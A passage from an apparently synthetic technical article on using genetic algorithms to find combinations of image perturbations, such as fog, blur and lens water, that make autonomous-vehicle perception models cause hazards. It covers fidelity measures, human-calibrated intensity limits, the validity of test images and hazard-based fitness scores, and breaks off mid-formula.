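# Genetic algorithms for finding image perturbations that make perception models fail dangerously

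## What the method looks for, and the terms it uses

Self-driving cars, drones and other robots often rely on a perception model, which is a learned model that turns sensor data (here, camera images) into detections, classes, segmentations or control commands. The model learns from a finite set of images and can fail when smoke, blur, water on the lens or sensor noise makes a new image look different from them. A tester can add these effects to images artificially and record how the model responds. Choosing what to add is hard because the effects interact and the number of possible mixtures is enormous. A genetic algorithm is one way to choose. It tries a batch of mixtures, scores each by the danger it causes, and builds the next batch from those with the highest scores.

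*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) presents a testing tool built on a driving simulator. It showed a case in which a detector coped with either of two image effects alone, but the combination led to a hazard even at a lower intensity. As a hypothetical example, a car with automatic emergency braking might detect a pedestrian through light smoke or through a wet lens, but miss the pedestrian and fail to brake when smoke and water occur together.

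A tester who tries one effect at a time would pass this detector, but trying every mixture is rarely practical. Ten effects, each absent or present at one of five strengths, give 6<sup>10</sup> mixtures, or about 60 million. Testing them all at one second each would take almost two years. Ferreira and colleagues also found that applying the same effects in a different order changes the image slightly, so there are even more cases to test.

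A perturbation is a controlled, artificial change to an image, such as blur, fog, noise or a blocked region. Its intensity level is the strength at which the tester applies it, and level 0 means it is absent. A configuration is one choice of perturbations, their levels and, where it matters, their order. For example, "smoke at 2, lens water at 1, everything else at 0" is a configuration.

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the model's training data. People also use the term for conditions that the system was never meant to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the two senses. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers must show that the car is safe. A rare sign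 that appears in only a few training images can lie inside that domain and still be beyond what the model has learned. Perturbation testing deals mostly with the second situation, such as fog that the car is supposed to handle but that rarely appears in the training images.

Fog, darkness and blurred sensors cause covariate shift, in which the distribution of the images, *p*(*x*), changes while the relation between image and label, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, fog changes the picture of a street, but a pedestrian in the street is still there. Testers can therefore reuse the clean image's label for the perturbed image, unless the perturbation is so strong that nothing recognisable is left.

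### Model error and hazard

A model error is a wrong output of the perception model, whether or not it could lead to harm. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian. Many model errors never become hazards. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian on the far pavement for a single frame, the car most likely drives on safely.

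Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked out a way to find the situations in which an error can matter at all. Their main example is an emergency braking system that has to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle ahead. They first simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and note the starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe. Call this set *U*<sup>+</sup>. Then they repeat the exercise with a classifier that is always wrong, which gives a second safe set, *U*<sup>−</sup>. The region where a misclassification can cause a violation is

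*U*<sub>rou</sub> = *U*<sup>+</sup> \ *U*<sup>−</sup>,

that is, the starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with useless perception. Elsewhere the classifier makes no difference to the outcome: either the car is too fast and too close to stop in time, or it has room to spare. The method looks for misclassified pictures inside the region only, and then reruns the complete system with the real classifier to see whether the car actually violates the distance rule. An always-wrong classifier may not be quite the worst case, since a detector that flickers between right and wrong could in principle upset a controller in ways that a constant error does not. As a first filter the comparison is still very useful, because it needs no images.

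A model's average error is a weak guide to how the system will behave. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) measured the errors of 82 driving models on recorded data, then ran the same models on simulated routes. The simulation was a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs steer the system and so change the images it sees next. Each driving score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions such as collisions. Two error measures recommended by an earlier study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers' own measure, which gives more weight to moments when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. The 82 models were variants of one basic design, some of them deliberately weakened by switching off random parts of the network, so the exact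 figures may not carry over to other systems.

The relation is weak partly because the direction of an error matters as well as its size. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for aerial navigation, grouped 180 encounters with obstacles by whether the predicted path passed closer to the obstacle than an expert's path did, or farther from it. Average prediction errors were similar in the two groups, but the collision rate was 37.2% when the predicted path passed closer and 13.1% when it passed farther away.

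A perturbation search that only counts wrong outputs will return many configurations that endanger nobody, and it may miss a rarer one that does. False detections can also be dangerous. In the *SiMOOD* simulations, condensed water on the lens made the detector report something that was not there, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway in response to such an error is a hazard.

### Five kinds of out-of-distribution image

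In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) sorted out-of-distribution (OOD) images into five kinds. They built 79 datasets of traffic signs and everyday objects, covering all five kinds, to test safety monitors, which are components that watch a classifier while it runs and cancel outputs that look unsafe. A perturbation search can produce only some of these kinds of image.

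| Kind | Meaning | Within reach of a perturbation search? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Deterioration from small sensor faults or interference from the surroundings | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Known classes with changed characteristics, such as brightness, contrast or dimensions | Partly: changes to the picture, not to the scene |
| Novel classes | Objects of a class absent from the training data | No |
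| Anomalies | Severe sensor faults that rob the image of its meaning, such as a black frame | Yes, but a wrong output is then almost inevitable |
| Adversarial inputs | Small modifications that make the model fail with high confidence | Yes, if the search controls fine patterns or patches |

The boundary between perturbed images and novel classes is fairly clear from how the 2021 benchmark produced its images. For noise and distributional shift, Ferreira and colleagues applied 19 transformations, including snow and fog, at different strengths to existing images. Transformations could not produce novel classes, so the researchers used a second dataset, for instance by showing Belgian traffic signs to a classifier trained on German ones.

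Distributional shift includes cases that blur and noise cannot produce. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a later survey (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), divides it into covariate shift and semantic shift. In covariate shift, such as fog, the content of the scene is unchanged. In semantic shift, familiar objects have unfamiliar attributes or appear in odd arrangements, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer. Finding semantic shifts like these requires a search over scenes.

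Anomalies are easy to generate but mostly uninformative about the model, since no classifier can identify the sign in a black image. They can still be useful for testing the whole system, because a camera may fail this way and the car should respond safely when it does. Adversarial inputs, unlike the other kinds, are designed by someone. A search over fog and blur looks for failures that can happen without an attacker, but the same algorithm can imitate an attacker if it is allowed to change individual pixels.

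### Why OOD status does not settle the question

Two sets of experiments suggest that images unlike the training data are not always dangerous, and that some dangerous images closely resemble it, so the strangest images are not necessarily the ones to search for.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how much safety a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would add. They paired each of three standard datasets of small images with nine OOD sets: three with novel classes, three with covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected exactly those images. They then compared its rejections with the images the network got wrong.

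The perfect detector's rejections matched the network's errors poorly. The median share of errors it caught was below 93% for novel classes, the most favourable case, and lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. All the errors it missed were on ordinary test images. For the shifts and attacks, it also rejected a large proportion of correct answers. In one illustration, a brightness change at level 2 reduced the network's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its predictions were still right. Guérin and colleagues point out that calling those brighter images OOD is subjective, unlike checking whether the network classifies them correctly. The study also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking depended on the task. The monitor that caught the most errors did not stand out at spotting OOD images.

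The 93% figure depends on how many ordinary images each scenario mixes with the OOD ones, and it comes from classifying small images, a task far removed from driving. Whatever the exact figure, an image can be clearly OOD without causing a model error, let alone a hazard. *SiMOOD* starts from the same observation and searches for perturbations that lead to hazards.

An image also doesn't have to be OOD to make a model fail. Ordinary test errors suggest this, but one can always dispute whether a misclassified photograph really resembles the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed that doubt by rendering all the images themselves. They produced about half a million pictures of 3D objects in 11 categories and drew the camera and lighting settings from fixed, known distributions, with ten numbers describing the camera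 and eleven describing each light. A new picture with settings from the same ranges belongs to the training distribution by construction.

CMA-Search starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It draws several slightly different camera settings, renders and classifies a picture for each, and keeps the settings that give the network the least confidence in the right class. It then shifts the next draw toward those settings. The search stops at the first wrong answer or after 15 rounds. Against ResNet18, a widely used image network, it found an error for 71% of the starting pictures, with an average change in camera position of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting instead worked in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Against ViT, a transformer network, the camera search succeeded 85% of the time. The misclassified pictures in the ordinary test set showed no clear pattern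 in camera position or viewing direction, so a tester could not have listed the bad viewpoints in advance.

These percentages are probably higher than a good detector would give, because the networks were mediocre. On fresh pictures of familiar objects, ResNet18 was right 75% of the time and ViT 58%. If a quarter of all pictures already cause an error, finding one close to a correct picture is less surprising. Each percentage also rests on 20 starting pictures, with ten repeats. But high accuracy on random samples does not rule out nearby errors. Madan and colleagues also ran the search on a much simpler problem, telling apart points from two separate boxes in a space of 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks scored above 99% on random test points, yet the search found an error near almost every correct point until the training set became very large. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million training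 points did not prevent this.

Strange-looking images are often harmless, so the search has to run the model on every candidate rather than score images by their strangeness. Familiar-looking images can also make the model fail, so it is worth keeping low intensity levels in the search and checking the clean image first. If the detector misses the pedestrian with every perturbation at level 0, a miss with smoke added is not evidence that the smoke caused it.

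### The search in outline

Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a space of possible tests and a fitness function, the score used to rank them, and an algorithm uses the scores of earlier tests to choose what to try next. Random search chooses tests without using earlier scores. Guided search can be noticeably more effective. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), which concerns networks that assign a class to each pixel, the best version of the proposed search produced images on which the median overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random generation (1 is perfect). Deeper, a tool for testing lane-keeping networks described in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, offers several search algorithms: a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation,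 and evolution strategies, the family that includes CMA-Search.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, here configurations, and repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates them. Suppose one configuration contains smoke at level 2 and another contains lens water at level 1, and each makes the detector less confident about the pedestrian, though it still detects them. Selection favours these two over configurations that don't affect its confidence. Crossover, which builds a new candidate from parts of two old ones, can then put smoke and water into the same image, and mutation, a small random change, can raise or lower a level. The algorithm may therefore find the dangerous mixture after a small fraction of the 60 million possible tests. This requires a graded score. If the fitness function recorded only whether the car hit the pedestrian, smoke alone and water alone would score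 no better than a clean image, so selection would not steer the algorithm towards combining them.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick the perception model, the system around it and the images or scenes for the test, and confirm that the model works on them without perturbations.
2. Choose the perturbations and their intensity levels, with limits that keep the images realistic and recognisable.
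3. State which hazard the test is about, and write a fitness function that rises as the system gets closer to it.
4. Create a first population of configurations, usually at random.
5. Apply each configuration, run the model or the whole system, and compute the score.
6. Select, recombine and mutate to form the next population, and return to step 5 until the evaluation budget (the number of candidates or the computing time allowed) runs out.
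7. Rerun the dangerous configurations to confirm them, and compare the yield with that of random search on the same budget.
8. Trace the causes, fix the model or the system, and test again.

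## Choosing the perturbations, their strengths and their limits

A search can find only the failures that its perturbations can produce, so the tester has to choose them carefully. Most of the image effects are available ready-made. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to a standard set of test photographs. Each kind comes at five fixed severities. Unlike a genetic algorithm, ImageNet-C measures average performance. It applies one intended corruption at a time to every photograph and averages a model's errors over all kinds and severities. Later tools adopted many of the effects and the five-level scale.

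### The PerturbationDrive catalogue

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes a software library for testing driver-assistance systems. The library's 38 static perturbations, which change one frame at a time, fall into eight groups.

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, speckle and impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels); JPEG compression artefacts |
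| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur; low-pass filter |
| Weather and light | Frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast |
| Distortion | Elastic deformation, pixelation, sharpening, sample pairing (blending two regions of the image) |
| Geometry | Shear, scaling, translation, rotation, reflection |
| Graphic patterns | Black splatter, dotted lines, zigzag lines, overlaid edges, cut-out rectangles |
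| Colour and tone | False colours, phase scrambling, histogram equalisation, white balance, greyscale, saturation, posterisation |
| Generative | CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one visual domain to another; artistic style transfer |

The list comes from a literature review by the same three researchers for *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025). They went through papers in ranked order until ten in a row added nothing new. The list is therefore a good record of what researchers have tried, but not of what appears in road images, where zigzag lines and posterised colours are rare.

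Static snow effects are generated separately for each frame, whereas real flakes move smoothly through a video. PerturbationDrive has two kinds of moving effect. For overlays, the library takes a clip of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare filmed against a green screen, makes the green transparent and plays the clip over the camera images in step with the simulation. For precipitation on the lens, it treats each droplet or flake as a particle with a position, size and velocity, and changes these slightly at random in every frame. The droplets slide down the image and cover different parts of the scene in turn.

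The library can also confine a perturbation to the parts of the image that the model relies on. A method called Grad-CAM marks the pixels with the most influence on the network's output, and the library turns them into a mask *M*, with values near 1 where the perturbation should appear and 0 elsewhere. If *I* is the original image and *Î* the fully perturbed one, the result is

*I*\* = *M* ⊙ *Î* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *I*,

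where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The tester can instead select the least influential pixels, or the same number of pixels at random. The random mask is a useful control, because it shows whether the location of the damage matters or only its extent. Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, so a tester who has only the model's outputs cannot use it.

Few tests need the whole catalogue, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) offers a systematic way to shorten it. The researchers began with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and another library, and compared them with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between a light source and a computer vision program. Forty-five matched an entry on the checklist, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. These 31 covered eight entries, and the researchers kept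 one transformation for each. This method ties every perturbation to a possible real-world cause and removes near-duplicates. Including five kinds of blur, for example, would make the search space much larger without adding many new kinds of failure.

### Setting the intensity levels

Leonhard and colleagues set the levels by eye. They increased each perturbation until a person could no longer reliably interpret the scene, then set the maximum just below that point, reasoning that little can be learned from a model's failure on an image no person could read either. They divided the range into five equal steps, which gives each perturbation six possible settings, including level 0.

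This procedure is quick, but the maximum depends on who is looking, which images they look at and for how long. Equal steps in a filter's setting also don't change the picture by equal amounts. Brightening a dark street can make a pedestrian easier to see, while the same setting on a sunlit street washes them out.

Hu and colleagues replaced the tester's eye with an experiment on about 2,000 people. They first defined a scale of visual change that does not depend on the filter:

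Δ<sub>v</sub> = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of the eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 perturbed pictures, and the researchers looked for the value of Δ<sub>v</sub> at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

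On ordinary photographs the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour changes. By this measure, people seem to tolerate much more blur than colour distortion. The limit for frost was only 0.61 on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, so a tester cannot reuse these limits for a different kind of image. The short viewing time also matters, because someone who studies a picture at leisure will probably accept stronger perturbations than someone who glimpses it. Levels set by eye may therefore be too high for a task in which a driver has to react at once.

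Fixed severity scales don't match these limits well. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C goes beyond what people tolerate for brightness, but stops short of it for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. The two judgements partly conflict. One likely reason is that spotting a car is easier than many other recognition tasks, which again suggests setting the limits using the images and task of the actual test.

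None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirement that accuracy should not drop at perturbation strengths people tolerate, though the drop was often small. On ordinary photographs, ResNet50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, one model lost eight percentage points under contrast changes. These figures are averages over randomly chosen strengths of a single perturbation, whereas a search would look for the worst cases among them.

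A tester may not need a new human experiment for every filter. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) proposes checking whether people can tell two corruptions apart. If they cannot, the human data for one can be reused for the other. This cut the experiment from about five and a half hours to five minutes.

### What to leave out

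Some perturbations are unsuitable at any strength. Lambertenghi and colleagues reduced the 38 types to 32 before running their tests. They removed rotation, shear and reflection, which can push the road out of the frame, turn it upside down or duplicate it, so that even a person could not tell how to steer. They also removed both generative methods, because CycleGAN works properly only on images like those it was trained on and style transfer added unrealistic textures and colours. Zoom blur was too slow, taking 95.6 milliseconds per frame when a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.3. Such a delay can make the car react late and cause a failure unrelated to perception.

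Another problem is that geometric changes can change the correct answer. If a filter shifts a street scene to the left, the pedestrian's true position shifts too, and the old label is wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore excluded the entire geometry group from a task in which the model labels every pixel. They kept scaling and translation for lane keeping, but those results need careful interpretation. A sideways shift looks much like the view from a car that has drifted off centre, so a model that steers to correct the drift may be responding sensibly to the picture.

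### Order and the size of the search space

A configuration with several active perturbations applies them one after another. If *T*<sub>1</sub> comes first and *T*<sub>*n*</sub> last, the perturbed image is

*x*′ = *T*<sub>*n*</sub>(… *T*<sub>2</sub>(*T*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) …).

The order of the perturbations can decide whether an object remains visible. For example, in an 8-bit greyscale image, where 0 is black and 255 is white, a pixel on a pedestrian's pale coat might have the value 180 and a neighbouring pixel on the wall behind might have the value 220. Brightening adds 80 to each value and caps the result at 255. Lowering the contrast moves each value halfway towards the middle grey, 128.

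| Order | Coat | Wall | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten, then lower contrast | 180 → 255 → 192 | 220 → 255 → 192 | 0 |
| Lower contrast, then brighten | 180 → 154 → 234 | 220 → 174 → 254 | 20 |

In the first case, both pixels reach the maximum value, so the edge between the coat and the wall is permanently lost. In the second, the edge becomes fainter but remains.

Testers can limit the number of orders by applying perturbations in the order in which they occur in a camera image: fog in front of the lens, water on the lens, sensor noise, then compression. This fixed order also prevents impossible images, such as those in which fog partly hides sensor noise. Testers should also watch for unplanned steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, and point out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight compression damage.

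With six settings for each of *n* perturbations and a fixed order, there are 6<sup>*n*</sup> configurations. If the order can vary, the number is the sum of 5<sup>*k*</sup> · *n*! / (*n* − *k*)! for *k* from 0 to *n*, where *k* is the number of active perturbations. The times below assume one simulated run per minute.

| Perturbations | Configurations, fixed order | Time to test all | Configurations, free order |
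|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 | 21.6 hours | 18,321 |
| 8 | 6<sup>8</sup> = 1,679,616 | 3.2 years | about 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 15 | 6<sup>15</sup> ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 890,000 years | about 4.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

With four perturbations in a fixed order, a tester can run every combination in a day and needs no genetic algorithm, but with eight, a search becomes worthwhile. These figures are for a single scene, and each additional road or traffic situation multiplies them. PerturbationDrive keeps the search space smaller by using one perturbation, its level and a road in each test. It also ranks the perturbation types by their effect so that the algorithm can treat the type as a number.

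Some perturbations are random, so the same configuration can produce different images on different runs. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for example, gave each photograph its own pattern of fog, because real fog varies even at a fixed strength. PerturbationDrive records the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that a tester can recreate the image that caused a failure.

### Measuring fidelity with SSIM and KID

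Perturbations calibrated separately can still make an image unreadable when combined. For example, a pedestrian can remain visible under level 5 fog or level 5 blur alone but be completely hidden when both are applied. A search produces too many images for people to inspect them all, so testers use automatic measures of fidelity, which is how closely the perturbed image resembles the original. Some searches also use fidelity as an objective.

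SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two versions of the same image. It moves a small window over both and compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark inside it. For a window in images *A* and *B*,

SSIM = (2*μ*<sub>*A*</sub>*μ*<sub>*B*</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(2*σ*<sub>*AB*</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>) / [(*μ*<sub>*A*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *μ*<sub>*B*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(*σ*<sub>*A*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>*B*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)].

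Here *μ* is the mean pixel value, *σ*<sup>2</sup> the variance and *σ*<sub>*AB*</sub> the covariance, which is high when the two windows brighten and darken in the same places. The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

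*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index can differ sharply from what people see. It exaggerates differences near black. An entirely black image and one with the value 2 everywhere look the same to most people, but the formula gives 6.5 / (4 + 6.5), or about 0.62. The same difference of 2 near white gives almost exactly 1. SSIM can therefore indicate heavy damage in night scenes where there is hardly any. It can also stay high when colours change, because the images are usually converted to greyscale first, and pairs of plainly different colours scored about 0.99. Averaging over the whole image is a further problem for safety tests, because a small dark patch that completely covers a distant pedestrian barely lowers the score.

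KID, the kernel inception distance, compares two sets of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced it to judge image generators. An image network called Inception first converts each image to a list of *d* numbers that describe its visual features. The similarity of two such lists, *a* and *b*, is

*k*(*a*, *b*) = (*a*<sup>T</sup>*b* / *d* + 1)<sup>3</sup>.

KID is the average similarity between different images within the first set, plus the same average for the second set, minus twice the average similarity across the sets. A value near 0 means the two sets have similar features, and larger values mean they differ more. The estimate is unbiased, so a small sample does not push it systematically up or down.

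KID is suited to judging whether a whole batch of images still looks like camera footage. Because it compares sets, it cannot identify which image is unreadable, and a few ruined images may go unnoticed among hundreds of good ones. It also doesn't check that each perturbed image still matches its original. If a generative filter erased a pedestrian from one street and added a similar one to another, KID could remain almost unchanged while both labels became wrong. SSIM is better suited to comparing single images.

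### How often test images are invalid

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the model's task. A valid image need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be recognisable. The researchers ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs, and asked 220 people to label the results. Two people saw each image, and the researchers set aside any on which the two disagreed.

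Most images were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. Among the valid house-number images, only 38% on average kept it. Sinvad, a generator that changes images through a generative network, produced house numbers that people accepted as valid 90% of the time, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. When the digit had changed, the model's "error" could have been the right answer. House numbers are small and blurry, which makes this problem worse. On everyday photographs, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label with every generator, though only 20 images per generator were sampled.

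Searching for failures makes the problem worse. Every image in the study was one that the classifier had got "wrong", and perturbing an image until its true label changes is an easy way to produce that result. A genetic algorithm rewarded for wrong outputs will tend to produce such images unless the tester prevents it with intensity limits or a validity check.

Automatic validity checks can mistake unfamiliar images for invalid ones. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola (2021) used a generative network trained on the model's data to recognise invalid images, and concluded that three test-generation techniques produced many of them. But such a check measures likeness to the training data. When Riccio and Tonella compared this method and a similar one with human judgement, the two agreed with people 78% of the time overall. For handwritten digits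 with altered lighting and small blocked areas, though, both rejected nearly two thirds of the images as invalid although people could read them. A perturbation test deliberately produces unfamiliar images, so such a filter may discard the cases the tester wants.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) examines photographs of power lines in South Korea. A company had used a generative model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths, to test its fault detector for Canadian conditions. Two labellers agreed on 6,493 of the resulting images, and judged only 54.2% of those valid. Some of the others were too distorted, some contained objects that the generator had invented, and some had gained or lost a defect such as a cracked insulator. In a second dataset, made by applying ordinary brightness, contrast, frost and compression filters to CIFAR-10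 images, 80.7% were valid. The datasets differed in both images and criteria, so the gap does not precisely measure the advantage of simple filters.

Ghobari and colleagues also checked how well 13 image measures predicted human verdicts on validity. SSIM's correlation with those verdicts was 0.54 on the power-line images and only 0.11 on CIFAR-10. The best measure for the power-line images, which compares features from a neural network, reached 0.78 on them and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. A single fidelity threshold copied from another project is therefore unreliable. Instead, they trained a small classifier on all 13 measures and asked a person about the images it classified with low confidence. On the power-line images, 96% of the resulting verdicts were correct, with people labelling 19.5% of the data.

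### Which perturbations cause failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their 32 perturbations on two driver-assistance tasks. In the first, the SegFormer network assigned every pixel of a computer-rendered street scene to a class such as road or vehicle. The overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged 0.66 on unperturbed images. In the second, the DAVE-2 network controlled steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They ran each perturbation 50 times in each simulator, at five levels on each of ten roads. Without perturbations, the car completed every road.

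| Perturbation | Average overlap, SegFormer | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Splatter | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Translation | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

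The ranking changes almost completely from one column to the next. Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer and nearly harmless for the driving network, whereas black splatter had the opposite pattern. Snow stopped the car on most runs in one simulator and on very few in the other, even though the driving network had the same design in both. A tester should therefore not drop a perturbation because it did little damage to another model. It is safer to trim the list after a short trial of each perturbation on the actual system.

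The completion rates also combine failures of very different seriousness. Strongly increased saturation caused 27 failures in Donkey Car, all of them timeouts in which the car stayed on the road. Fog caused 23 failures in Udacity, and the car left the road in all of them. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because a single run accounts for two points. The study tested the perturbations only one at a time, not in combination.

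### Filters as stand-ins for real weather

Many of these effects only crudely imitate real conditions. PerturbationDrive's fog filter lowers the image's contrast and saturation, while real fog hides distant objects far more than near ones. A snow filter adds flakes but leaves the road bare, and a rain filter does not make the road reflect headlights as real rain does. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that many common perturbations do not represent natural conditions, and that real sensors have noise and wear that a simulation cannot fully reproduce. A model might fail on artificial fog but work in real fog, or the reverse. This is less of a problem for blur, compression and blocked pixels, which filters can copy fairly directly.

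Crude filters can still expose and repair weaknesses that matter in more natural weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained SegFormer further on filtered images, then tested it in rendered weather that it had not seen in training. Its overlap score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. After training on perturbed roads, the driving network completed 57% of test roads in simulated fog, up from 14%, and 78% in snow, up from 35%, but its steering became less smooth in most conditions.

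Some of this gain may have come from more training on new scenes, because the study had no comparison model trained on the same extra scenes without perturbations. SegFormer's score on clear images also rose, from 0.663 to 0.718, but by much less than in fog or rain, so the filters probably did contribute. SegFormer's results before the extra training also support this conclusion. On the same rendered route, its score under the fog filter ranged from 0.67 to 0.29 depending on the level, and its score in rendered fog, 0.365, fell within that range. However, similar average scores do not mean that the model made the same mistakes, and the rendered weather was itself artificial.

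Another reply, from Hu and colleagues, is that if people can still recognise a car in an odd-looking image, a system that takes over their task should recognise it too. This justifies treating the failure as a weakness of the model, but it doesn't show how often that weakness will matter on the road. Generating more lifelike images has its own problems, since almost half of the generated weather images in the power-line study were invalid. Filters are practical because they work on recorded photographs and in any simulator, and take a few milliseconds per frame. It is sensible to search with filters and then repeat the most dangerous cases with rendered weather or real recordings. Passing the filtered tests is only weak evidence that the system is safe in real fog.

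## Scoring a perturbation by the danger it causes

The fitness function determines which configurations the search keeps, and therefore largely which failures the tester finds. The simplest scores compare the model's outputs with the correct ones. Scores based on the car's motion take more work because they need a simulation or at least a braking formula, but they reflect actual harm much more closely.

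### A braking example

Suppose a car travels at *v* = 10 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The system needs *t*<sub>r</sub> = 0.2 s to react after the detector first reports the pedestrian, and the car then brakes at *b* = 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

*d*<sub>stop</sub> = *v* *t*<sub>r</sub> + *v*² / (2*b*) = 2 + 8.33 = 10.33 m.

If the first detection comes at distance *d*, the stopping margin is *m* = *d* − *d*<sub>stop</sub>. Say that fog delays the first detection to 12 m. The margin is 1.67 m, and the car stops in time. Smoke combined with water on the lens delays it to 9 m. The margin is then −1.33 m, and the car hits the pedestrian at

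*v*<sub>i</sub> = √(*v*² − 2*b*(*d* − *v* *t*<sub>r</sub>)) = √(100 − 84) = 4 m/s.

### From wrong outputs to impact speed

The score with the weakest link to harm is the loss of confidence,

*f*<sub>conf</sub> = *c*(*x*) − *c*(*x*′),

where *c* is the model's confidence in the right answer, *x* the clean image and *x*′ the perturbed one. For a model that labels every pixel, the tester can use the fall in the average overlap between predicted and true regions:

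overlap = (1/*C*) Σ *TP*<sub>*c*</sub> / (*TP*<sub>*c*</sub> + *FP*<sub>*c*</sub> + *FN*<sub>*c*</sub>).

Here *C* is the number of classes. For each class *c*, *TP* is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to *c*, *FP* is the number it wrongly assigned to *c*, and *FN* is the number it should have assigned to *c* but didn't. For a detector, the simplest equivalent is the share of objects it misses.

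Such scores can rank the two braking cases in the wrong order. In a hypothetical recorded approach with one frame per metre from 30 m to 1 m, the pedestrian and four parked cars appear in every frame, making 150 objects to detect. In fog, the detector misses the pedestrian in the 18 frames from 30 m to 13 m and one parked car in all 30 frames, or 48 objects. With smoke and lens water, it misses the pedestrian in the 21 frames from 30 m to 10 m but finds every parked car. The accuracy loss is 32% in fog and 14% with smoke and water, so the search would rank the fog higher, although only the smoke and water cause a crash.

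Counting only the objects that matter corrects the order. One way to do this is

*f*<sub>obj</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>),

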